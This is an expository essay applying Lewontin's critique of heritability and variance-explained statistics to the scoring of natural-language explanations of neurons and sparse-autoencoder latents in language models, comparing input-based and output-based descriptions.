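The best-known statement of the objection is the American geneticist Richard Lewontin's 1974 paper, *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes*. Fisher had died in 1962, so the two never debated it. Lewontin was responding to more recent work, including that of the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had argued in 1969 that, because IQ is highly heritable, differences in average score between black and white Americans must be partly genetic.

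Lewontin gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks is a fair measure of his contribution. But if one only mixes the mortar and the other lays all the bricks, it makes no sense to divide the credit by comparing the amounts of mortar and brick. Genes and environment are like the second pair. Lewontin argues that analysis of variance, which he calls a "local analysis", avoids this problem only by replacing the original question with one about differences from the average. The answer to that question depends on which genotypes and environments are present and in what numbers.

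He thinks geneticists should instead study the norm of reaction, a table that gives the phenotype for every combination of genotype and environment. Here is a small invented example for plant height.

| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Genotype 2 | 20 | 10 |

Suppose that a field contains equal numbers of the two genotypes, and that a proportion $p$ of each grows in environment A. The average height of genotype 1 is $10p + 20(1-p) = 20 - 10p$, and that of genotype 2 is $10 + 10p$. Half of all the plants are 10 high and half are 20 high whatever $p$ is, so the total variance is always 25. The variance between the two averages is the square of half their difference, $25(1-2p)^2$. Genotype therefore explains a share

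$$\frac{25(1-2p)^2}{25} = (1-2p)^2$$

of the variance in height.

| Plants in environment A | Average of genotype 1 | Average of genotype 2 | Explained by genotype | Explained by environment | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 11 | 19 | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| 100% | 10 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The norm of reaction is the same in every row, so any plant would respond in the same way to a change of environment or genotype. Yet the share of variance explained by genotype ranges from 0% to 100%. It would also be 100% if only environment B occurred, although genotype 1 would then be taller. Environment explains 0% throughout, even though moving any plant from one environment to the other changes its height by 10. If the field held only genotype 1, split equally between the two environments, environment would explain 100%. Because each factor's share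 depends on how common the other factor's values are, Lewontin calls the apparent separation of causes an illusion.

The environment may account for a small share of the variance because the trait hardly responds to it, or because everyone in the population lives in much the same environment, and the analysis doesn't show which. Even a trait with a heritability of 100% may change completely after a simple change of environment. Lewontin notes, for example, that doctors can treat inherited disorders of metabolism.

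Lewontin allows one exception, the additive case, in which the difference between two genotypes is the same in all environments. The lines of the norm of reaction are then parallel, and a difference measured in one population holds in the others too. But he rejects the usual grounds for assuming additivity. In particular, researchers who find little interaction in one population have usually looked at a narrow range of environments, where little would show up anyway. He gives data on how well fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes survive at three temperatures. A few kinds survive badly at all three, but most of the lines cross.

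Lewontin argues that the only proper use of analysis of variance in human genetics is to predict how fast selection can change a population and to reconstruct how it did so in the past. For everything else, he proposes that geneticists "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities".

### A share of variance without any interaction

The plants are an extreme case, but variance explained is an unreliable guide to causes even when effects do add. The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes the point with the simplest possible model in *Of Variance Explained; or, Chronicles of Deaths Smoothed* (2012). Let $Y = a + bX + \epsilon$, where the noise $\epsilon$ has variance $s$ and is unrelated to $X$, and let $v$ be the variance of $X$. A researcher who knows the true values of $a$ and $b$ will get

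$$R^2 = \frac{b^2 v}{b^2 v + s}.$$

With $b = 2$ and $s = 4$, $R^2$ is about 0.01 if $v$ is 0.01, 0.5 if $v$ is 1, and 0.99 if $v$ is 100. The effect of $X$ on $Y$ and the typical size of the error in predicting $Y$ are the same in all three cases. You also can't determine the slope from $R^2$ alone. A slope of 2 with $v = 1$, a slope of −2 with $v = 1$, and a slope of 1 with $v = 4$ all give 0.5.

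$R^2$ can therefore be very low for a true model and high for a false one. In a simulation in the University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?*, a straight line fitted to data generated from a curve gets an $R^2$ of 0.85. Kellermann's *Fun with R2* quotes the general rule that a high $R^2$ isn't evidence for a model and a low one isn't evidence against it.

Shalizi's other example uses daily deaths in Chicago from 1987 to 2000. A smooth curve fitted to the date alone "explains" about a third of the variance. A model based on temperature and air pollution explains 27%, and adding the date raises that to 30%. It makes sense to say that heat and pollution explain some deaths, but the date does not cause any. The calculation does not distinguish the two cases, so people have to rely on what they already know about heat and calendars.

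### What the defenders of heritability reply

*Heritability and Etiology*, by the philosopher Jonathan Egeland (2023), is the fullest recent reply to Lewontin. Egeland agrees that it makes no sense to ask how much of one person's weight comes from genes. A 70 kg person's weight can't be divided into, say, 50 kg from genes and 20 kg from the environment. But it does make sense to ask how much of the variation in weight within a population comes from genetic variation, and heritability measures that share. The answer applies to one population at one time, as Fisher had said in 1918.

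Egeland then claims that a heritability above zero is evidence of causation. Such a heritability means that genes and trait are associated, and if other explanations of the association are unlikely, changing the genes would change the trait. Doctors reason in the same way about smoking and cancer. Egeland says only that heritability makes a causal link more probable, and only when genes and environments do not strongly interact or correlate.

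Egeland gives several answers to the charge that the analysis is local. Whether a result carries over to other populations is an empirical question, and high heritabilities for general intelligence do recur in countries with different cultures. A result that doesn't carry over may still be causal in the population where it was found. Requiring a cause to work in the same way under all possible conditions would rule out many causal claims in medicine, since nobody has examined the effect of sugar on diabetes in every environment. It is also possible to know a cause without knowing its mechanism, as doctors know that a third copy of chromosome 21 lowers IQ without knowing all the steps in between.

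The other part of the defence is that strong interaction seems to be rare. Many reported interactions between genes and environment have failed to replicate, and Egeland says the genuine ones are usually too small to hide the main effects. One exception is cognitive ability, whose heritability depends on social class in the United States but not in other Western countries. If interaction is generally weak, an analysis of one population can be extended to others with some confidence.

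These replies refute the claim that heritability is useless. In the field with 90% of plants in environment A, genotype explains 64% of the variance, and it is correct to conclude that genotype affects height. But a grower who concludes that genotype 2 always grows taller, and sows it in environment B, will get short plants. In the evenly divided field, heritability is zero even though genotype affects the height of every plant. So a positive share of variance can be evidence of a cause, but it doesn't show what that cause does under other conditions, and a share of zero is poor evidence that there is no cause.

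Part of the disagreement is over words. *Heritability and Genetic Causation* (Oftedal, 2005) compares Lewontin with one of his main critics, the philosopher Neven Sesardic, and suggests that they have different concepts of genetic causation and are interested in different problems. Others think analysis of variance fails even on its defenders' terms. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006) accepts that one factor may be responsible for more of the variation in a population than another, but in later work Northcott argues that analysis of variance is the wrong tool for measuring the relative strength of causes, and proposes a different measure.

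### Two causal versions of variance explained

Some recent work tries to repair the share of variance instead of defending it. Stratton and Thor (2026), in *The Explanatory Power of Causal Effects*, define a "causal $R^2$". A researcher first runs an experiment to find $m(x)$, the average outcome if everyone in the population were given the value $x$. The researcher then shifts $m$ by a constant, so that its average matches the average outcome, and checks how well it fits ordinary data from outside the experiment:

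$$CR^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - m(X))^2\big]}{\text{Var}(Y)}.$$

The causal $R^2$ leaves out the part of the ordinary $R^2$ that comes from other causes that vary along with $X$. Suppose $X$ has no effect on $Y$ but has a correlation of 0.9 with the variable that fully determines $Y$. The ordinary $R^2$ is 0.81, and the causal one is 0. In a large American experiment on class size, the size of the class predicted 8% of the variation in reading scores but causally explained only 3%.

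The causal version still describes only one population. Stratton and Thor found that salt raises blood pressure by similar amounts in men and women, yet it causally explains 7% of the variation in men's blood pressure and less than 1% in women's. They say the measure is mainly for explaining existing variation, not for predicting the results of a policy. The measure equals the ordinary $R^2$ whenever the cause is independent of everything else that affects the outcome, as genotype is in the field of plants, so in that example it also gives 0%, 64% and 100%.

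Zhao (2026), in *A Counterfactual Perspective of Heritability, Explainability, and ANOVA*, starts from individuals. Imagine giving each individual a second genotype $G'$, drawn at random from the same population, while keeping the environment $E$ fixed. The counterfactual share is

$$\xi = \frac{\text{Var}\big(Y(G,E) - Y(G',E)\big)}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)}.$$

In the field of plants, half of the time the new genotype is the same as the old one and the height doesn't change. Otherwise the height rises or falls by 10. The variance of the change is therefore $\tfrac12 \times 100 = 50$, and $\xi = 50/(2 \times 25)$, or 100%, whatever the mix of environments. This version counts genetic effects even when they cancel out on average.

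| Plants in environment A | Ordinary share | Causal $R^2$ | Counterfactual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The constant 100% is specific to this example. For Hogben's flies, the counterfactual share of strain is 68% when the two temperatures are equally common and 100% when there is only one. In both examples, it is impossible to tell from the number which genotype has the higher trait value, or in which environments.

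Zhao also points out that even unlimited data may not determine $\xi$, because nobody can observe the same individual with two different genotypes. In one of Zhao's examples, genes act only by changing the response to an unobserved part of the environment. If that response is twice as strong as the other influences, the ordinary heritability is 0 and the true counterfactual share is one third, but the data are compatible with any share from about 13% to 100%.

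### Texts as environments

We can apply this to a neural network by treating the unit's activation as the genotype, the text as the environment, and a number in the output, such as the logit for "she", as the phenotype. The unit's norm of reaction is then a table of what that logit would be at each level of activation in each text.

The correlation score is even further from measuring causes than heritability is. Heritability is a share of the variance in the trait that people want to explain. The square of a correlation score is a share of the variance in the unit's activation, which corresponds to the genotype in this analogy, while the network's output corresponds to the trait. The criticism of $R^2$ applies directly to the correlation score, and Lewontin's criticism would apply to any attempt to extend the score to the output.

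Shalizi's formula shows how much the choice of texts can affect the score, even when the explanation is equally accurate on all of them. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 on the tokens that its explanation covers and 0 on the rest, apart from unexplained variation with a standard deviation of 2. If the explanation covers one token in 1,000, the variance of the predictions is about 0.1, $R^2$ is $0.1/4.1$, or 0.02, and the correlation is 0.16. If researchers include enough strongly activating passages that the explanation covers one token in ten, the variance of the predictions is 9, $R^2$ is $9/13$, or 0.69, and the correlation is 0.83.

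Now suppose that researchers measured how much of the variance in the output the unit explains. Its effect could still reverse from one kind of text to another, like that of the plants' genotype, and it takes only two later neurons to bring this about. Let the unit's activation $a$ be 0 or 1, and let $c$ be 1 in texts of one kind and 0 in texts of another. If one later neuron raises a logit and the other lowers it, the total contribution can be

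$$\text{ReLU}(a + c - 1) - \text{ReLU}(a - c).$$

This contribution equals $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $-a$ when $c$ is 0, so the unit raises the logit in the first kind of text and lowers it by the same amount in the second. If the unit is active half of the time in both kinds, its activation explains 0% of the variance in the contribution when the two kinds are equally common, 47% when 90% of texts are of the first kind, and 100% when all of them are.

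Such a reversal weakens the claim that a high correlation score shows what the unit does, but not the claim that replacing the unit with its simulation would preserve its effect. The ablation score equals the square of the correlation if the output responds to the unit with the same slope everywhere, which is the additive case that Lewontin allowed. The reversal changes the slope from +1 to −1 in half the texts, but the damage from a wrong activation depends on the square of the slope, so the replacement would work just as well. However, "raises this logit" would be false in that half, and an input description could predict the activation perfectly without mentioning the difference between the two halves.

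How often this happens in real models is an empirical question, as Egeland says of genes. Some evidence suggests that strong reversals are not typical. Shone and Dunlap, for example, found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. But Lewontin's warning about narrow ranges applies here. Researchers who examine a unit only on the passages that activate it most see a small set of similar environments, and they would probably find little interaction even if there were a lot elsewhere.

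Both fields also face the problem of correlated causes. Egeland discusses an old thought experiment about a society that keeps red-haired children out of school. Genes for red hair would predict low test scores there, although discrimination would cause them. Freese (2006), in a commentary on Lewontin's paper, describes a more realistic case. Better medicine may reduce the direct role of genes in a disease while increasing their indirect role, because genes also influence the traits and circumstances that help people benefit from treatment. In a network, many units respond to the same text at once. A unit that is active whenever the model writes "she" may play no part in producing the word, if a second unit that responds to the same passages causes the model to write it.

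### Where the analogy breaks down

Lewontin thought that nobody could measure norms of reaction for complex human traits, because researchers can't put the same genotype into a range of environments. In a network, a researcher can hold a text fixed, set the unit to 0, then 5, then 10, and record the logit each time, which gives one row of the norm of reaction. Running the same text twice with different activations also gives the pair of outcomes that Zhao's share requires, which no geneticist can observe in a person. This would remove the uncertainty between 13% and 100%, at least for the texts tested.

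A share of variance was often the best measure geneticists could get, whereas for networks it is a way to save computing time. Testing each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons at 11 levels of activation on 1,000 texts would take about 3.4 billion runs, even with only one neuron changed at a time. If a unit's effect were nearly the same in every text of a modest but varied sample, a researcher would have good grounds to stop testing and treat the unit as additive.

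Which texts to use depends on the question. For someone who wants to know how a unit behaves on the kind of text a model ordinarily handles, a sample of that text is the right population, and a share of variance in the output is informative about that behavior. Someone worried about unusual inputs needs the rows of the table that such a sample leaves out. Even a complete row is not an explanation. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that Lewontin's own examples hide how hard it is to get from differences between locations to the measurable factors that cause them. A researcher who finds that a unit raises a logit in one group of texts and lowers it in another must likewise find out what about the texts makes the difference.

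## The case for describing a unit by its effects

Lewontin wanted geneticists to measure what each genotype does in each environment instead of inferring it from a share of variance. Supporters of the third view of the correlation score want something similar for units in a neural network. They say that a description of the inputs that activate a unit covers only half of what there is to know about it, however well the description scores. The other half, in their view, is the unit's effect on the output, which has to be described and tested separately.

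*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that is active mainly in sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it makes the model favour the concept of war. Describing only the unit's inputs or only its effect would be misleading, but together they suggest that it promotes "war" in social and commercial contexts, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, also recommends describing both what causes a component to activate and what happens as a result. It adds that passages with high activation provide only correlational evidence, even about what causes the activation.

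### Simple effects with complicated inputs

Paulo and colleagues define an output feature as one that causes an easily explained property of the model's output. Their example is a latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 42 layers. When the latent is active, the model produces words associated with reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. Its detection score is 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for random explanations and a median of 0.74 for latents from SAEs of this size.

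An explainer could describe the reputation latent by its inputs, as active where the next words are likely to concern reputation, but a simulator could use that description only by predicting where such words are likely to come next, which is the subject model's own task. Paulo and colleagues give this as their first reason for preferring output descriptions. An explainer can describe the effect just by noticing a simple pattern in the output, whereas to describe the inputs it has to approximate all the computation that leads up to the latent, which may become very hard as subject models become more capable.

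Their other reason is that an output description rests on causal evidence. Someone who wants to steer a model needs to know what a latent causes. They also cite earlier arguments that causal evidence holds up better when the data change. The causal argument applies to every unit, whereas the argument from simplicity applies only to units like the reputation latent. The apostrophe latent, for instance, is easy to describe by its inputs or its outputs.

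### Two ways to write an output description

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two methods that an automated pipeline can run on millions of units. The first, VocabProj, reads the unit's direction through the model's output vocabulary. Let $v_f$ be the direction that the unit adds to the residual stream, meaning the output weights of a neuron or the decoder direction of a latent. The method computes

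$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f),$$

where LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation step and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn the residual stream into logits. The result $w$ has one number for each entry in the vocabulary. The entries with the highest numbers are the ones the direction promotes most, and those with the lowest are the ones it suppresses most. An explainer, GPT-4o mini, receives the top 50 and bottom 50 and writes a description. None of this requires running the model on any text.

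The second method, TokenChange, does intervene. It runs the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each and records the logits at every position. It then runs the same passages again with the unit's activation held at a chosen high value, and averages the change in each vocabulary entry's logit over all positions and passages. The explainer receives the 20 entries with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest.

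Both methods need little computation because they don't require searching a large corpus for passages that activate the unit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that the usual method, which they call MaxAct, needs about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj to describe all the units in the neuron layers of Gemma-2 2B, and about 390 times as much as TokenChange, even with a modest corpus of 25,000 passages.

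Researchers can combine descriptions of a unit's inputs and effects in several ways. Gur-Arieh and colleagues either give the explainer the raw material from all three methods at once or join the finished descriptions end to end. They got worse results when they had a language model summarise the finished descriptions. *Circuit Insights* uses a language model to merge the tokens that activate a unit with those it promotes and suppresses. *ADAG* (2026) keeps inputs and effects separate. It uses one prompt for input descriptions, in which the explainer may refer only to words that come before the activation, and another for the kinds of continuation the neuron contributes to.

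### Testing both halves

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions of about 12,000 neurons and latents from four language models. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read each description and wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five unrelated ones. The researchers recorded the unit's highest activation in each sentence. A description passed if the average of these activations was higher for the first five sentences than for the unrelated five.

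This test is much cruder than the correlation score, and its pass rates are not comparable between latents and neurons. A latent that is inactive in all ten sentences fails, because zero is not greater than zero. Most neurons have some activation on every token, so even a random description would pass about half the time. A pass rate of 50% is therefore reasonable for latents but very poor for neurons.

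In the output test, the subject model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", while the researchers hold the unit's activation at a fixed value. They use four values per prompt, which gives 12 short texts. They repeat this with two other units chosen at random to get two more sets of 12. A judge, GPT-4o mini, then reads the description and picks one of the three sets as the match, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

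The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, with the input test first. The margins of error are 1 to 3 percentage points.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B, residual-stream latents | Gemma-2 2B, latents from neuron layers | Llama-3.1 8B, residual-stream latents | Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
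| MaxAct, best of several by correlation score | – | – | – | 89.8 / 39.0 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, raw material | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, joined end to end | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

The second row is the most relevant to the correlation score. The research group Transluce had written several explanations for each neuron and kept the one whose simulation scored best. These explanations have the highest input score in the table, but the judge matched them to the right texts only 39% of the time. If the judge guesses whenever it doesn't recognise the right set, it recognised the set for about 8.5% of neurons. Selecting explanations by correlation score therefore produced explanations that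 described the neurons' inputs very well but revealed little about how the neurons affect generated text.

The output methods did not do very well on neurons either. VocabProj's 45.8% corresponds to recognising the right set for about 19% of neurons and guessing on the rest. The test must be part of the difficulty, since steering a single neuron may leave no recognisable trace in 25 tokens of text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that neuron layers are harder to steer with because they change the residual stream gradually.

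The table doesn't quite support their claim that output methods beat MaxAct on the output test across all models. For the residual-stream latents of Llama-3.1, MaxAct did as well as TokenChange and clearly better than VocabProj, so descriptions of the inputs were as useful for recognising the effects as descriptions of the effects themselves. At the other extreme, for latents from the neuron layers of Gemma-2, MaxAct was barely distinguishable from guessing. How much an input description reveals about a unit's effect evidently depends on the kind of unit and on the model.

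Combining the methods raised scores on both tests. For Gemma-2's residual-stream latents, the output score rose from 49.2% to as much as 66.9%, and the input score rose from 56.6% to 66.6%. Some of the gain on the input test may come from the combined descriptions being longer, which gives Gemini more material for writing a sentence that happens to activate the unit. *SAEExplainer* (2026), a later method for explaining latents, uses both tests.

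### How often the two descriptions agree

The defence of the correlation score assumes that a unit's effect usually follows from its inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give a rough estimate of how often this happens. For 100 random latents from Gemma-2 2B, they compared the MaxAct description with the VocabProj description, using descriptions that passed both tests.

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share | Example |
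|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling such as horror and fantasy, in both |
| Output description is more general | 23% | Bird species and wildlife; birdwatching as an activity |
| Different aspects that fit together | 23% | Political events and milestones; days, weeks and months |
| No clear relation | 13% | Notable places and organisations; self-reflection and purpose |

Someone who had only the input description would be right about the promoted tokens in the first group and roughly right in the second, which together make up 64% of cases. In the other 36%, they would miss something important. Input descriptions are therefore useful evidence about function, but there are too many exceptions to assume that any particular latent's effect matches its input description. The comparison may also overstate or understate the agreement, since the output descriptions come from reading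 weights and not from observing what the latents do.

Output methods can also describe units that have no correlation score because they are never active in the sampled text. Up to 29% of the latents in some Gemma-2 SAEs are "dead" in this sense. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead latents and used their output descriptions, and the tokens behind those descriptions, to write prompts to try to activate them. The prompts activated 62% of the latents in the residual stream and 9% of those in the neuron layers. In most of the successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

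### Scoring an intervention

Paulo and colleagues use a continuous score for output descriptions instead of a pass or fail. Let $z$ be a description, $x$ a prompt and $I$ an intervention on a unit. The subject model continues the prompt twice, once normally, which gives a text $g$, and once under the intervention, which gives a text $i$. The intervention score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)}\big[\log p_M(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)}\big[\log p_M(z \mid g)\big]\Big],$$

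where $G_I(x)$ and $G(x)$ are the distributions of texts with and without the intervention, and $M$ is a second language model, the scorer. The scorer reads a text followed by a statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something. The score depends on the probability it gives to $z$ as the name of that something. Suppose that "reputation" has a probability of 0.001 after ordinary text and 0.02 after steered text. That prompt contributes $\log(0.02/0.001)$, or about 3. A score of zero means that the steered texts give the scorer no more reason to expect the description than ordinary ones do.

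An obvious objection is that a strong enough push can make any effect look clear. If researchers add a very large multiple of some direction, the model may produce the same few tokens after every prompt, and describing those tokens is trivial. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at equal strength, which they define as

$$\sigma(I; \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_I(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

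Here $\pi$ is the set of prompts, and $p$ and $p_I$ are the model's next-token probabilities without and with the intervention. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For example, suppose an intervention raises the logit of a single word whose normal probability is 1%. The divergence is 0.25 when the word's probability reaches about 26%, 0.5 when it reaches about 42%, and 4.5 when it reaches 99%.

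The strength of an intervention has to be measured by the change in the output because equal multiples of two directions can have very different effects. For each latent, Paulo and colleagues search for the multiple that brings the divergence within 10% of a target. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the same idea in their output test, with targets of 0.25 and 0.5 and both a positive and a negative push for each.

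The rest of the procedure resembles the input pipeline. Paulo and colleagues choose 40 passages in which the latent is active and cut each one off at the first active token to make a prompt. They give the explainer ten of these prompts, along with the tokens whose probability the intervention raised most, and it writes a short summary such as "numbers". For scoring, the subject model continues each of the other 30 prompts by up to eight tokens, with the intervention applied from the last token of the prompt onwards.

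In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, trained latents scored higher than the latents of a random, untrained SAE pushed at the same strength, and the gap was larger for stronger pushes. The explainer's descriptions also scored higher than the same descriptions shuffled among latents. These controls answer much of the objection, because if every push of a given strength had a clear effect, the random directions would have scored just as well. The random directions remained hard to describe even in the last layers.

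Equal strength does not remove the problem entirely. To reach a target, researchers may have to push a latent with little natural influence far beyond any activation it has on real text. The score then measures what the direction could do, which may differ from what the latent normally does. Large pushes can also damage the output. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated their output test on 800 units with targets of 0.5 and 1, the results were similar but the texts were more degenerate.

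Paulo and colleagues also compared intervention scores with fuzzing scores, which measure how well an input description identifies the active tokens. They found a slight negative correlation. Many latents with poor input descriptions had effects that were easy to describe, as expected of output features. The two scores apply to different descriptions of the same latent, so the result shows only that latents with easily described inputs are not, on the whole, the ones with easily described effects. It does not show that good input descriptions are bad at predicting effects.

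### Effects that pass through later layers

A unit can affect the output directly, by adding a vector that the unembedding matrix turns into logits, or indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. Suppose that a unit with activation $a$ adds $a\,v_f$ to the residual stream. Let $h_l$ be what a later layer $l$ would receive without the unit, $\delta_l$ the change that the unit makes to it, and $g_l$ the function that the layer computes. Leaving out the final normalisation, the unit changes the logits by

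$$W_U\Big(a\,v_f + \sum_l \big[g_l(h_l + \delta_l) - g_l(h_l)\big]\Big).$$

VocabProj measures only the first term, the direct effect. Sharkey and colleagues make this criticism of all methods that apply the unembedding matrix to internal vectors. Measuring the rest of the effect requires an intervention. If a unit's direction promotes no particular token but activates a later neuron that promotes "war", VocabProj will produce an uninformative list of tokens. As expected, VocabProj scored worse on the output test in early layers, which have more layers after them, and gradually improved in later ones.

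The lists of promoted and suppressed tokens can be misleading even where the direct effect matters. *Circuit Insights* warns that they often include random terms unrelated to the unit's function, and its prompt tells the explainer to ignore them if they are incoherent. Some functions also do not correspond to particular tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention units that track a token's position in the text, which a list of words is unlikely to capture.

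TokenChange and intervention scoring include indirect effects because they run the whole model, but they also have trouble with early layers. Paulo and colleagues found consistently low intervention scores for these layers. A unit near the start of a network may only mark a word as part of a name, and dozens of later units may use that information for different purposes. The unit's effect on the final output may have no short description, even though its role is simple. For such a unit, a description of its inputs may be more informative than a description of its effects.

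Another option is to describe an early unit's effects on other units instead of on the output. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that researchers might extend methods like VocabProj to read a component's effects on intermediate parts of the network. This would still describe the unit by its effects, but the description would be useful only to someone who already knew what those other parts do.

### Whether one output description is enough

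Even when a unit has clear effects, a list of the tokens it promotes describes it well only if those effects are much the same in every context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether this is true of latents from layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. They removed the same latent in many contexts where it was active and recorded how all the logits changed. They rescaled every change to the same length and compared the directions. The average similarity between pairs of changes is close to 1 if the latent always pushes the logits the same way, and about 0 if it pushes them one way in half of the contexts and the opposite way in the rest.

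One group of latents came from tasks in which the model has to use information in the prompt. In the simplest task, a random sequence of words appears twice, and the model must repeat the word that followed the sequence the first time. The researchers selected latents that were active in at least 90% of the examples and confirmed that these latents matter for the tasks. In one SAE, removing the nine latents selected for a labelling task cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, whereas removing nine others with similar activity left it at 94% on average. Yet only three of the 239 latents selected across all the tasks and SAEs had effects in one consistent direction. Most had effects that were diffuse or fitted no pattern the researchers tested for.

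Latents involved in recalling which country a city belongs to had more orderly effects. Depending on the SAE, between 14% and 36% of those with enough data showed signs of structure in a few directions, but only 25 of 10,632 had a single consistent direction. Hoang and colleagues conclude that a latent can be interpretable and causally important without being a reliable direction for steering. Arad and colleagues (2025) had already argued that steering works only with some kinds of latent.

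These figures probably overstate the inconsistency. The rescaling gives contexts where removing the latent changes almost nothing the same weight as contexts where it changes a lot, and very small changes are likely to be erratic. The study also covers only one layer of one small model. Still, the result is a serious problem for TokenChange, which averages the changes over many contexts. If a latent raises "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, the average will contain a little of both and will not show that the latent helps with copying.

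The problem is less serious for output descriptions that take the form of a rule. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examines a neuron whose existing description is "'is' when referring to state capitals". Each prompt involves a city, such as Dallas, and the correct answer is the capital of its state, in this case Austin. In most of the examples, scaling this neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value was enough to change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The researchers call the group containing this neuron "say a capital". That description holds across the examples, although it refers to a different token for each state. To find such a rule, an explainer needs each change in the output together with the prompt in which it occurred, which the explainer of Paulo and colleagues has for its ten prompts.

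## Whether a high score shows when a unit is active

Researchers who have tested directly whether a high correlation score shows when a unit is active found that it does so only partly. If an explanation scores 0.9, the unit should be active on texts that fit the explanation and inactive on the rest. People who disagree about the unit's effects mostly assume that this is true.

### An audit of the best-scoring neurons

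Huang and colleagues ran the first such test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They randomly sampled 300 of the about 1,700 neurons in OpenAI's release whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on every string that fits the explanation and on no others.

The researchers built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each. For the second, they searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron is active and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether each string fits the explanation. They checked the results by hand and found that over 95% of the sentences were valid. Because GPT-3.5 is unreliable at spelling, they used a program for explanations about the form of words.

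On average, 64% of the strings that fit an explanation activated its neuron (precision), and 50% of the strings that activated a neuron fit its explanation (recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56. Randomly paired neurons and explanations had an F1 of 0.00, so the explanations clearly contain information about the neurons. But even these neurons, which were among the best-explained 0.6% of the model, were on average inactive for more than a third of the strings that fit their explanations.

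Some of the mistakes follow a pattern. A neuron with the explanation "days of the week" also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it tended not to respond to weekdays that did not follow "on". Another neuron, whose explanation was small or minor changes, was about as active on big or major ones. When the researchers inspected 100 explanations of neurons that were active on strings outside the explanation, they found at least six that omitted the opposite of the stated concept. In most cases, the extra strings formed a coherent concept unrelated to the explanation.

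The correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1, so within this group, a higher score gives no reason to trust an explanation more. The original score may still be informative in general, because all 300 scores lie between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range can hide a relationship that holds over the full range.

The precision figure also needs care because it is measured on a list of strings that fit the explanation, not on ordinary text. Suppose a neuron is active on "2000" but not on "2001", and its explanation covers both years. If the list contains each year equally often, precision is 0.5. If "2000" is ten times as common as "2001" in ordinary text, precision on that text is 10/11, or about 0.91.

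The test may make the explanations look worse than they are for two other reasons. First, it counts any activation above zero, however weak, whereas OpenAI had said only that a score above 0.8 means the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activity. Second, many explanations are vague. Over 30% of those in the release contain "related to", and Huang and colleagues point out that "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" could either include or exclude question marks. Neither reason would explain why a neuron described as responding to minor changes responds to major ones.

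### How broad explanations get perfect scores

The example of the two years comes from Huang and colleagues, who use it to show how an explanation can be half wrong and still get a perfect correlation score. As in the Extra Labels Test, the mistake will probably show up only if one of the random texts contains something that the explanation wrongly covers, which here is "2001". If a proportion $q$ of all texts contain it, the chance that at least one of five random texts does is

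$$1 - (1-q)^5 \approx 5q.$$

If $q$ is 0.1%, five random texts will expose the error about 0.5% of the time. A researcher would need about 3,000 random texts for a 95% chance that at least one contains "2001".

Even when the error appears in the test, it lowers the correlation only slightly. Suppose the test has ten fragments of 64 tokens, and the simulator predicts activity correctly on five tokens and wrongly on a sixth. The correlation is then about 0.91, which would still put the explanation among the best in OpenAI's release.

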